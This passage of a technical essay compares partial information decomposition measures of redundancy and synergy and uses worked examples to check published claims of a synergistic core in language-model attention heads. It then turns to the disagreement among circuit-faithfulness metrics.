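| Synergy | 0 | 0.211 |

Each witness has unique information when the overlap is zero, but neither does when the overlap is at its maximum, because either would serve equally well alone. The benefit of hearing both then counts as synergy. $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ gives the left-hand column, while BROJA and MMI give the right-hand one.

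Some conclusions hold for every nonnegative decomposition. If $C$ is negative, there are at least $-C$ bits of synergy, and if $C$ is positive, there are at least $C$ bits of redundancy. If the first source is the stronger one, it has at least $I_1-I_2$ bits of unique information. The weaker source isn't guaranteed any, because its unique information is always zero under MMI.

The segment shrinks to a point if one source carries no information about the target, or none beyond what the other carries. If the second witness heard about the toss only from the first, and repeats the report correctly eight times in ten, the second witness carries 0.173 bits about the toss, all of it redundant under every nonnegative decomposition.

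Economists and statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and missing survey answers are a standard example. Suppose 80% of a sample answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of those say yes. The share of the whole sample who would say yes is then between 48% and 68%, depending on how the other 20% would answer. Manski recommends reporting that range before adding an assumption to narrow it, so that readers can distinguish what comes from the data from what comes from the assumption. The segment is the same kind of range, and choosing a redundancy function corresponds to adding the assumption. But unlike the missing survey answers, which could still be collected, the correct overlap can't be found by further observation and may not exist.

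### The order of the measures

The named measures fall in a fixed order along the segment. Van Santen and colleagues show this by writing several of them in a common form. In this form, redundancy is the largest co-information among the distributions that share certain features with the real one, or zero if that value is negative. Holding fewer features fixed makes this set of distributions larger, so the maximum cannot decrease.

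| Definition | What the imagined distributions share with the real one |
|---|---|
| Hi-Fi (zero overlap) | Everything |
| $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | All three pairwise relations, with one extra distribution in which the target is the sources' only link |
| BROJA | Each source's relation to the target |
| MMI | Only the amount of information each source carries |

The overlap therefore never decreases from one row to the next, whatever the data. $I_{\min}$ is not known to have this form, but its redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) showed that the BROJA functions bound every other measure with this property, so $I_{\min}$ is at or above BROJA. *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* (2022) notes that the axioms make MMI the largest redundancy a two-source decomposition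 can have.

The measures are often far apart, although Van Santen and colleagues found no violation of the order in 800 random distributions. BROJA's median position was at the top of the segment when all the variables had two values, and 63% of the way up when they had three. The median for $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ was between 13% and 23% of the way up.

Measures that allow negative parts can give values outside the segment. Those that Van Santen and colleagues tested produced a negative part in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the kind of distribution. The bounds therefore do not constrain the shared-exclusions measure, although it still satisfies $R-S=C$. Kolchinsky's definitions do not satisfy the equation. For the two coins that match 80% of the time, his redundancy and synergy are both zero, but the co-information is +0.278 bits. Below, "every definition" means every definition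 that satisfies the three equations.

### A ranking that reverses

Studies often rank components by synergy, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do with attention heads, and the choice of definition can reverse such a ranking. For example, suppose there are two pairs of sources, each with a single target, and all variables are Gaussian. In pair A, the sources correlate with the target at 0.6 and 0.4 and are uncorrelated with each other. In pair B, both sources correlate with the target at 0.6 and with each other at 0.3.

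The formulas that Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, derives for this setting need only the three correlations. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the source-target correlations and $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the sources,

$$I_i=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r_i^2),\qquad I_{12}=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1-r_{12}^2}{1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}}.$$

For pair A, the fraction in the second formula is 1/0.48, so the sources together carry 0.529 bits. For pair B, it is 0.91/0.406, which gives 0.582 bits. MMI redundancy is the smaller of $I_1$ and $I_2$. $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ redundancy is the larger of $[C]^+$ and $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r_1^2r_2^2)$, which is 0.043 bits for A and 0.100 bits for B. Synergy is redundancy minus co-information.

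| Bits | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First source alone | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Second source alone | 0.126 | 0.322 |
| Both together | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Co-information | −0.082 | +0.062 |
| Synergy with zero overlap | 0.082 | 0 |
| Synergy under $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Synergy under $I_{\min}$, BROJA or MMI | 0.208 | 0.260 |

Pair B is more synergistic under MMI or BROJA, but under $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ pair A has about three times as much synergy as B. Both results are correct under their own definitions, and more data would not resolve the disagreement. MMI counts all the information the weaker source carries as redundant, which adds the same amount to the synergy. Because pair B's sources are equally strong, this addition is large enough to outweigh the difference in co-information.

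A is still net synergistic and B net redundant under all of these definitions. One pair has more synergy than the other under every nonnegative decomposition if its lowest possible synergy is above the other's highest. Possible synergy ranges from 0.082 to 0.208 for A and from 0 to 0.260 for B. These ranges overlap, so the data alone do not determine which pair has more.

Even the agreed verdict that pair A is net synergistic depends on measuring information in bits. The two sources are uncorrelated, and each makes its own contribution to predicting the target. The second source alone removes 16% of the target's variance. Once the first source has removed 36%, the same 16 points are a quarter of what is left. Because bits depend on proportional reductions, the second source then provides more information than it does alone. Barrett observes that this kind of net synergy disappears if one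 measures information by the variance removed, since 36% and 16% add up to 52%. He suggests that variance might be the better measure for Gaussian variables. Pair B is net redundant on either scale.

### Four levels of claim

Van Santen and colleagues sort claims into four levels, numbered 0 to 3, each requiring more than the one below. An AND gate with two coin tosses as inputs can illustrate all four.

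Level 0 contains everything that the mutual informations determine. The co-information is −0.189 bits, so the gate is net synergistic, and every nonnegative decomposition gives it at least 0.189 bits of synergy.

Claims at level 1 depend on the measure. "The gate has 0.5 bits of synergy" is true under BROJA, but $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ gives 0.27 bits. The claim is still informative if it names the measure, because BROJA's value describes how redundant the sources could be if one kept only their relations to the target.

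At level 2, a researcher tests the data against a class of models, in this case distributions in which the variables are related only in pairs. The *triadic* part, $I^{(3)}$, is the entropy of the most random distribution that reproduces all three pairwise relations, minus the actual entropy. It measures the structure that appears only when all three variables are considered together. For the exclusive-or, every pair of variables is independent, so the pairwise model is three separate coin tosses with 3 bits of entropy. The actual entropy is 2 bits, which leaves a triadic part of 1 bit. For the AND gate, the triadic part is zero because the pairwise relations already determine the whole table of probabilities, so the gate's synergy requires no three-way structure, however large the chosen measure makes it.

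A claim of triadic synergy can be tested by multiplying the estimate of $I^{(3)}$ from $N$ observations by $2N\ln 2$ and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution. If noise flips the AND gate's output one time in ten, the triadic part rises to 0.077 bits. With 2,000 observations, the statistic would be around 213, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Level 1 has no comparable test, because no observation could contradict the convention that puts MMI at the top of the segment.

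Level 3 concerns mechanism, such as the claim that the two inputs act jointly on the output. The probabilities alone cannot establish it. A researcher also has to assume a causal order, rule out hidden common causes and selection effects, and specify the scale on which "no interaction" would hold. The scale matters even for the AND gate, which can be implemented by a unit that adds its inputs and switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. In a noisy version of this unit, the log-odds of the output are exactly additive, so the inputs do not interact on that scale. They do interact on the probability scale, where the best additive prediction misses a third of the output's variance.

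### Agreement that is certain in advance

Researchers often check a finding by repeating the analysis with other measures. For decompositions, some of the agreement between measures follows from the algebra and would appear with any data.

Whether redundancy exceeds synergy is the clearest example of a result that does not depend on the definition. The sign of their difference equals the sign of the co-information, which is the same for every redundancy function.

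In another case, Barrett's theorem shows that $I_{\min}$, BROJA and MMI coincide for Gaussian variables with a single one-dimensional target. *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (2021) notes that this equivalence has encouraged studies of real data to use MMI, which has a simple formula, in place of the better-motivated BROJA. That shortcut is legitimate under the theorem's conditions, but agreement among the three measures is then guaranteed and does not show that a finding holds across definitions. A comparison with $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, which is not one of the equivalent measures, would be a real test. The theorem does not extend to targets with several dimensions, where calculating BROJA requires solving an optimisation problem. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) solves that problem for Gaussian variables.

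Using a Gaussian model also fixes the answer to the level 2 question in advance. Pairwise correlations determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so its triadic part is always zero. A study that fits a Gaussian model to its data therefore cannot find triadic synergy, even if the data contain some.

In an example from psychology, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026, *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*) used questionnaire answers to study how one symptom, such as poor sleep, combines with all the others to predict a further symptom, such as fatigue. To have only two sources, they compressed the other symptoms into one summary variable with a few categories. They used MMI as their main measure and four others as checks, and reported that qualitative patterns were consistent across all five.

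On a depression questionnaire, no pairing of a symptom with a target had more synergy than redundancy. On an empathy questionnaire, 71% of the analysable pairings did. Van Santen and colleagues point out that the sign of the co-information determines which of the two is larger. The contrast between the questionnaires therefore does not depend on the choice of MMI, but the four additional measures could not have contradicted it and so add no support. Hourican and colleagues also say that the measures agreed on the order of the pairings by their share of synergy. That agreement is an empirical result, because the share depends on how redundancy is defined and the measures could have disagreed.

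The choice of MMI also explains why the symptom under study had almost no unique information in any pairing on the depression questionnaire. MMI always gives the weaker source no unique information, and a summary of all the other symptoms will usually be the stronger source. Hourican and colleagues connect the result to MMI and to the way they built the summary. They also warn that MMI can overestimate redundancy and "may underestimate synergy", but the second claim is wrong. Redundancy minus synergy is fixed, so a measure that overestimates one also overestimates the other, and MMI gives the largest synergy of any nonnegative decomposition.

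A claim that does not depend on the definition can still be affected by estimation error. Co-information calculated directly from $N$ observations of three variables with $L$ levels each is too low by about $(L-1)^3/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, which makes the data look more synergistic than they are. The empathy questionnaire had 1,973 respondents, and Hourican and colleagues reduced its answers to three levels, so the bias for three items is about 0.003 bits. They did not correct for this bias, and the average synergy in the most synergistic combination of subscales was only about 0.006 bits. The UK Biobank depression data, with 154,291 respondents, have almost no such bias, so some of the difference between the questionnaires may come from sample size.

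### Which end of the segment is cautious

Zero overlap is the safest definition for claiming synergy or redundancy, because it gives no more of either than the mutual informations require. MMI is the cautious choice for claims of unique information, because it gives the smallest unique parts. In the example of the two witnesses, someone arguing that each contributes something the other lacks should not rely on the zero-overlap figure of 0.211 bits, which is the highest that any nonnegative decomposition allows. Hi-Fi, a measure of feature importance, is least cautious about what a feature contributes uniquely, which is mainly what it is used to measure.

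MMI's synergy can consist entirely of overlap. Van Santen and colleagues simulated about 600 systems in which each of two sources simply adds to the log-odds of a yes-or-no target. Under MMI, synergy exceeded 1% of the joint information in 86% of the systems. In 46% of the systems, it exceeded that threshold even though the system was not net synergistic. Across all the systems, 68% of the synergy under MMI was overlap, which another definition could have set to zero.

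Assuming zero overlap can err in the other direction. Suppose both sources contain the same bit and each also has a private bit. The target consists of the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the private ones. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and the two together carry 2. The co-information is zero, so with zero overlap the decomposition contains no redundancy and no synergy, only 1 unique bit per source. This is hard to defend, since both sources contain the shared bit and neither alone reveals the exclusive-or. $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, BROJA and MMI all find 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

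The two-bit copy has the same three mutual informations, but zero overlap gives the answer most people want for it, so no rule based only on those three numbers can give the expected answer for both systems. The triadic part does distinguish them, because it is 1 bit for the system with the shared bit and zero for the copy. Van Santen and colleagues use this difference to define a *pairwise-reference* decomposition, which has zero overlap unless a system contains both redundancy in its pairwise relations and triadic synergy. It gives the expected answer for both systems. They recommend it as a refinement of zero overlap for claims of synergy, but it is a convention, like every choice of overlap.

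### More than two sources

With two sources, the definitions differ in only one free number. With three, a decomposition has 18 parts but the mutual informations give only 7 equations, which leaves 11 numbers free. With four, there are 166 parts and 15 equations, which leaves 151 free, and with five, more than 7,500 are free.

Everything said about two sources still applies if one merges the sources into two groups and treats each group as one source. MMI still gives the smallest unique parts, and Hi-Fi's values are still the largest possible. But the groupings constrain one another, so one often cannot choose zero overlap for all of them. In Rauh and colleagues' example, where the target lists two coin tosses and their exclusive-or, each source shares a bit with the other two together but nothing with either one alone. In a nonnegative decomposition, that bit must reappear as redundancy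 or synergy within some pair of single sources, although every such pair has zero co-information. Any one pair can have zero overlap, but the three pairs' overlaps must add up to at least 1 bit. Van Santen and colleagues found that in 21% to 79% of random systems with three sources, and in 51% to 100% of those with four, no nonnegative decomposition had zero overlap on all the groupings Hi-Fi examines.

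Another option is to give up the separate parts and report only combinations of them that entropies determine. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, develop two such quantities, which they called Shannon invariants in an earlier version. The *average degree of redundancy* is the number of individual sources that can provide a typical piece of the information about the target:

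$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

If three sources all copy the target, $\bar r$ is 3. If the target is the exclusive-or of all three, no single source provides any information about it and $\bar r$ is 0. The *average degree of vulnerability*, $\bar v$, counts how many sources are essential to a typical piece of information. Its formula replaces each term in the numerator of $\bar r$ with the information the corresponding source adds when all the others are known. It is 0 for the three copies and 3 for the exclusive-or.

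The two are not always opposites. If any two of three sources together provide a piece of information but no single source does, that piece adds nothing to either average, because no source provides it alone and removing any one source leaves a pair that still provides it.

Both quantities have the same value whichever redundancy function is used, and the number of entropies needed to compute them grows only linearly with the number of sources. Gutknecht and colleagues computed $\bar r$ for network layers with up to 2,048 sources, far more than a full decomposition can handle. However, these averages give less detail than a full decomposition. Both $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ equal 1 for the two-bit copy and for the system with the shared bit, so they do not distinguish the two systems.

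Measures that do not depend on the definition of redundancy can still support a finding about a neural network. Gutknecht and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared three layers of five neurons each, with the correct digit as the target. In all ten training runs, the earliest layer ended with a lower degree of redundancy than either of the deeper ones. When they silenced neurons one at a time, accuracy tended to fall most for the neurons that contributed most to the vulnerability measure $\bar v$, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they trained a layer with one randomly chosen neuron switched off at each step, its vulnerability fell by a factor of roughly 100. Silencing one of its neurons afterwards reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, against 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. These networks were tiny, and their activations were rounded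 to eight levels so that the entropies could be computed. But the comparison between layers does not depend on any definition of redundancy, and the silencing experiments link the vulnerability measure to the network's accuracy.

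## Checking published findings of synergy in neural networks

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues claim that language models have a synergistic core in their middle layers. This is a good finding to check because they describe each step of the analysis and follow it with experiments on the models. The evidence that middle-layer heads score differently from the rest is considerably better than the evidence that this difference should be called synergy.

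### Decomposing information over time

PID, as described so far, has several sources and a single target. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared two heads at one token with the same two heads at the next token, which gives two sources and two targets. They therefore used *integrated information decomposition*, an extension of PID by Mediano, Rosas and colleagues that Varley (2023) explains in detail in *Decomposing past and future*. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the sizes of the two heads' outputs at one token, and $X'$ and $Y'$ their sizes at the next. The method splits $I(X,Y;X',Y')$, the information that $X$ and $Y$ together carry about $X'$ and $Y'$.

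At the current token, a pair of heads can hold a piece of information in four ways: in both heads, only in the first, only in the second, or only in the two together. It can hold the information in the same four ways at the next token, which gives 16 parts. For example, information that moves from the first head alone to the second alone has been transferred, and information that moves from one head to both has been copied. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of these parts. *Persistent redundancy* is information that both heads hold at the current token and the next. *Persistent synergy* is information that only the pair together holds at both tokens.

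For an example of persistent synergy, suppose two bits change at random at each step, except that whether they match never changes. Neither bit alone predicts anything about the next step. Together they predict only whether the next two bits will match, which neither of those next bits reveals alone. Under all nonnegative definitions of redundancy, this system has 1 bit of persistent synergy.

Most systems have no such agreed answer. The undisputed quantities are the nine mutual informations between $X$, $Y$ or the pair and $X'$, $Y'$ or the next pair. They constrain the 16 parts but leave seven numbers free, whereas ordinary PID with two sources leaves one. Redundancy minus synergy is also the same under every definition in ordinary PID, but not in the extension. There, persistent redundancy minus persistent synergy depends on six of the seven free numbers, so two definitions can disagree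 about which is larger.

Persistent synergy follows from four simpler quantities:

$$S_{\text{persistent}}=S(X'Y')-S(X')-S(Y')+S(X'\cap Y')$$

The terms on the right are the present pair's synergy about the next pair as a whole, about each of the next values separately, and about whatever the two next values share.

### Which redundancy function the study used

The study's methods section defines redundancy with the formula for $I_{\min}$. That formula has a single target, but integrated information decomposition also needs a rule for information that two sources share about two targets. In 2023, Varley counted only three such rules in use, and none was $I_{\min}$. One was a time-lagged version of MMI, another came from the dependency lattice on which James and colleagues built $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, and the third generalised Ince's measure of common changes in surprise.

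The other evidence points to MMI. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite software from the Imperial MIND Lab, and its documentation lists Gaussian variables and MMI as the defaults for *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*. Riedl and Rosas (2026) state in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. So the researchers almost certainly used MMI and printed the wrong formula. Their methods section mentions no comparison with another redundancy function.

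Under MMI, persistent redundancy is the smallest of four mutual informations, as the documentation for BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.RedundancyphiID* sets out:

$$R_{\text{persistent}}=\min\{I(X;X'),\,I(X;Y'),\,I(Y;X'),\,I(Y;Y')\}$$

The wrong formula would matter little if $I_{\min}$ and MMI always agreed for Gaussian variables. But the theorem in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* covers only a one-dimensional target, and the next pair has two dimensions. Suppose two heads have no connection with each other, and the size of each head's output correlates at 0.8 with its own previous size. If the sizes are Gaussian, each head carries 0.737 bits about the next pair, all of it about itself. The definitions then give:

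| Definition | Redundancy about the next pair | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.737 | 1.474 |
| $I_{\min}$ | 0.443 | 0.886 |
| BROJA or $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | 0 | 0 |

$I_{\min}$ is lower than MMI because it takes the minimum separately at each target value. When one head's next value is unusual, that head has more specific information, so the minimum comes from the other head. Persistent redundancy is zero in all three rows because neither head predicts the other.

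### Synergy between unconnected heads

MMI also finds synergy where there should be none, which is a more serious problem than the wrong formula. The two heads are independent, yet MMI counts all 1.474 bits that the pair carries about its own future as persistent synergy. The same error occurs in the two-bit copy, but here it occurs twice. MMI treats the 0.737 bits that each head carries about the next pair as the same information. It then treats the two next values as sharing information about the present pair, which doubles the synergy. To compensate, four of the 16 parts are −0.737 bits each, although MMI never produces negative parts with two sources and one target.

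Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, identifies this as a general limitation. Synergy estimates of this kind cannot distinguish systems whose parts interact from disconnected systems whose parts each resemble their own recent past. By this measure, two unconnected bits that each keep their value between steps have 2 bits of persistent synergy, twice as much as the pair that preserves whether its bits match.

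This suggests another possible explanation for the synergistic core. The size of a head's output may change gradually over a passage of text, and more gradually in some layers than in others. For two unconnected heads, MMI gives 1.474 bits of persistent synergy when each head correlates at 0.8 with its own past, but 0.136 bits when that correlation is 0.3. If output size changes most gradually in the middle layers, those layers could rank as the most synergistic without integrating anything.

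We don't know whether this explains any of the pattern, but one could test it easily by pairing the first head's sequence from one prompt with the second head's sequence from a different prompt. Each head's sequence would still resemble its own past, but the token-by-token link between the two would be gone, so any remaining synergy would come from steadiness alone. The study's methods section doesn't describe such a control.

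### Other choices behind the layer pattern

Besides the redundancy function, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made at least six choices that could change the verdict.

| Choice | What they did | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attention heads, or experts in the DeepSeek model | The feed-forward parts of each layer |
| Activity | Size of the unit's output | A measure that keeps its direction |
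| Time step | One generated token | One layer, within a single token |
| Kind of synergy | Persistent synergy | All synergy about the next pair |
| Averaging | Over all of a unit's pairings | Only over units that feed into one another |
| Score | Synergy rank minus redundancy rank | Bits, or a share of the total information |

The experts in the DeepSeek model are parallel sub-networks, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately and contain a large share of a model's parameters.

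Recording only the size of a head's output can miss the information the head carries. A head might write a vector in one direction for singular nouns and an equally long vector in the opposite direction for plural nouns. Its output would distinguish the two perfectly, but its recorded activity would be the same for both. Size is a reasonable guide to large-scale patterns if it varies with content, but the study's results do not establish that it does.

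Treating each token as one time step also means that the analysis records some influence between heads as simultaneous correlation, because heads in early layers influence heads in later ones while the model processes a single token. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) suggests that such correlations can affect measured synergy. In its simulation of coupled random walkers, MMI synergy fell as the walkers interacted more strongly. When the researchers intervened on the system, synergy rose with interaction strength instead, and they traced the original decrease to simultaneous dependence between the walkers. They suggest that MMI synergy may sometimes measure how far the parts complement each other more than how they interact. They do not know how far their results extend to other systems, and a transformer is very different from a pair of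 random walkers. Still, the example shows that MMI synergy can fall as the interaction one wants to detect grows stronger.

Ranking may exaggerate the contrast between layers. Both rankings use the same numbers, from one up to the number of heads, so the differences between each head's two ranks must add up to zero across the model. If the middle layers are above zero, other layers must be below it. The conclusion that early and late layers rely on redundancy therefore means only that they are more redundant, relative to their synergy, than the middle layers of the same model. Ranks also hide the size of a gap, since two heads with neighbouring ranks might differ by a thousandth of a bit or by half a bit.

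The pattern does appear in several model families, and in both heads and experts. Randomly initialised networks do not have it, and it developed during training in Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released snapshots from different stages of training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. But training could also change how steady each head's output is, so these comparisons do not rule out steadiness as the explanation.

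*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, also reports synergistic cores across several architectures. It too uses integrated information decomposition, so its result adds evidence about more models but does not check the method.

The comparison with the brain has a similar limitation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the method from Luppi and colleagues' *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, which associates redundancy mainly with sensory and motor processing and synergy with complex cognition. Using the same method for both systems makes the results comparable. But if the method counts steady activity as synergy, it could do so in both brains and language models, and they would then resemble each other because of that error.

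### What the ablations and the training experiment establish

To measure the effect of an ablation, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues first had the intact model write a response. They then gave the same text to the ablated model and compared the two models' probabilities for each next token using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's probability for token $x$ and $q$ the ablated model's. If the intact model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the ablated model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Using the same text for both models was sensible, because otherwise one early difference could lead to very different responses and exaggerate the effect of the ablation.

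Removing the synergistic heads changed these probabilities more than random ablations did, and it disproportionately damaged mathematical reasoning. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads. But a random order draws heads from every layer, while the synergy order starts mostly in the middle layers. Testing whether the ranking adds anything to knowing a head's layer would require comparing the synergistic heads with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

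Other studies disagree about how much the middle layers matter. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several in which models lost little performance without some of their middle layers, and others in which these layers proved essential for generalising to new kinds of input. They suggest that the first group of studies used tasks that do not require integrating information. They may well be right, but testing this explanation means deciding beforehand which tasks require integration. Otherwise, any task on which the middle layers are dispensable can be counted as one that did not need synergy.

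Even a perfect ranking of these heads by importance would not show that synergy is what makes them important. Synergy implies something more specific about pairs. Each pair in the table carries information from one step to the next, and the entries give the bits lost by removing one unit or both.

| Pair | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random bits whose matching persists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
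| Two copies of one persistent bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two unconnected persistent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first pair is synergistic, and removing both units does no more damage than removing either. With redundant copies, removing one does no damage, but removing both does. With unconnected units, the losses add up, although that pair would have the highest synergy of the three under MMI. Ablating many heads one after another does not separate these cases, and a head that does an important job on its own will also change the output when removed. Removing high-synergy heads singly and in pairs would come closer to testing whether they are synergistic, although a language model's output probabilities are a less direct measure than bits in a toy system.

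In the training experiment, the researchers took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and trained only part of it in each run: the synergistic core, the redundant core or a random subset. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour behind its better attempts. They did five runs for each condition, each with 5,000 steps and eight attempts sampled per step. Training the synergistic core improved results on the MATH benchmark significantly more than training either alternative. With supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from worked examples, the synergistic core had no advantage.

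Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the synergistic core supports generalisation, because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. The result identifies parts of a model that are worth training, which is useful whatever one calls these heads. However, for each run the researchers report the best of six checkpoints, as measured on the benchmark itself. If a model's score fluctuates randomly between checkpoints, the best of six will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above its typical level. This raises the reported scores in all three conditions, but most in the one whose scores fluctuate most. Reporting the last checkpoint, or choosing one by its score on separate problems, would remove this doubt.

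### Studies that tried several definitions

Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) checked their finding much more widely in *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks*. A *Hopfield network* stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and can restore a whole pattern from a damaged version. For each neuron, the sources are the input from the other neurons and the correct value from the stored pattern, and the target is the neuron's output. In networks of 500 neurons with the classical learning rule, redundancy was high as long as the network could recall its patterns. Above about 0.14 patterns per neuron (70 patterns in all), recall failed, redundancy fell, and information unique to the input from the other neurons took its place.

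Their main measure was shared exclusions. They repeated the analysis with BROJA, $I_{\min}$, MMI and a pointwise measure by Finn and Lizier, and found small numerical differences but the same overall pattern. In the classical network, the neuron's output is the sign of the input from the other neurons, so once that input is known, the correct value from the pattern adds nothing about the output. All nonnegative decompositions coincide in this case, so BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI had to agree at every memory load, apart from small errors due to sorting the input into 60 bins. Only the agreement of shared exclusions and the Finn and Lizier measure is informative, because these two allow negative parts and could have disagreed.

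Blümel and colleagues then trained networks to maximise redundancy directly, which raised capacity to 1.59 patterns per neuron (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.61). Maximising the ordinary mutual information between the neuron's output and the correct value did just as well, at 1.62. They argue that redundancy is still the underlying principle, because almost all of that mutual information is redundant until the network reaches its capacity, and recall fails when the redundant share falls. The gain in capacity doesn't depend on this argument, since maximising mutual information, which has only one definition, also produces it.

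Riedl's study of groups of AI agents used two redundancy measures. As Riedl and Rosas describe it, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl wanted to know whether such a group is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas propose a general criterion: a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They argue that informal claims of emergence cannot be compared or disputed, but a claim about synergistic information can turn out to be false.

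They note that some "emergent abilities" of language models may come from how researchers score performance, and say that their own criterion avoids this problem. It does, but its result depends on the choice of redundancy function. One version of the criterion tests whether pairs of agents have any synergy about their joint next state. Two agents that stay close to their own previous guesses and never react to anything else would pass this test under MMI and fail it under BROJA.

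Another version avoids the difficulty. Let $V$ be some property of the whole group, such as its error, and $X_k$ the state of agent $k$. The criterion is then

$$\Psi=I(V;V')-\sum_k I(X_k;V').$$

$\Psi$ contains only mutual informations. If it is positive, then under every nonnegative decomposition the group's present state carries at least that much information about its next error that no single agent carries. Redundancy among the agents can make $\Psi$ negative even when synergy exists. In Riedl's experiments, both versions were significantly above zero. He also used the second redundancy measure and a null model to account for agents that merely resemble their own past. His conclusion is therefore better supported than the synergistic core finding, although his task was much simpler than what a language model does internally.

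Riedl and Rosas present the synergistic core as an established result, but note that it rests on pairs of heads and not on larger combinations. They also say that MMI may not be appropriate outside the Gaussian case, and that practitioners must choose a measure that suits their data and problem. They write that many of the competing definitions have been shown to "agree in practical scenarios". This is partly true, because the bounds on a nonnegative decomposition are sometimes close together, but the agreement then comes from the data and not from any similarity between the definitions. When two sources each carry a lot of separate information, as two heads doing different jobs would, the bounds can be far apart. A researcher can calculate the bounds for their own data instead of relying on how the measures behaved in other people's data.

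### Comparing synergy values across studies

Synergy values from different studies can rarely be compared directly, for example to say that one model is more synergistic than another. BROJA and MMI define synergy differently, and for the same two sources and one target, the MMI value is always at least as large as the BROJA value.

Two studies that both use MMI may still not be comparable. The documentation for BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.SynergyphiID* defines synergy as

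$$I(X,Y;X',Y')-\max\{I(X;X',Y'),\,I(Y;X',Y')\},$$

which is all the synergy that the present pair has about the next pair, whether or not it remains synergistic. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* likewise takes the joint next state as its target. For the two unconnected heads that correlate at 0.8 with their own past, this formula gives 0.737 bits, half the persistent synergy. BraiNets attributes the formula to Luppi and colleagues' 2022 work, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite the same team's 2022 brain study for their use of persistent synergy, so even a shared citation is no guarantee that two studies measured the same thing.

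Synergy totals are also hard to compare across studies of attention heads, Hopfield neurons and agents, because the sources and targets differ and the totals depend on how much information there was to divide. Dividing synergy by the total information removes some of this difference but not the effect of the definition of redundancy. The rank differences of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues are even harder to compare, because they add up to zero in every model. They can show where in a model the relatively synergistic heads are, but a model with hardly any synergy could have the same layer profile as one with a lot.

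## Other interpretability measures that give conflicting verdicts

Researchers also disagree about how to define several measures that are more widely used than redundancy, including the faithfulness of a circuit, the importance of an input and the similarity of two networks. Some of the competing definitions are different ways to estimate the same quantity, but most define different quantities. Only a few of these measures have anything like the bounds on redundancy, which show in advance what must hold under every definition.

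### Circuit faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation or circuit reproduces what the full model does. To measure it for a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices this involves:

- how finely to divide the model
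- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- what to put in place of the original activity
- at which tokens to intervene
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Their main test case was a circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". The score compares *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

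$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{F_{\text{right}}-F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}}-M_{\text{wrong}}}\times 100\%$$

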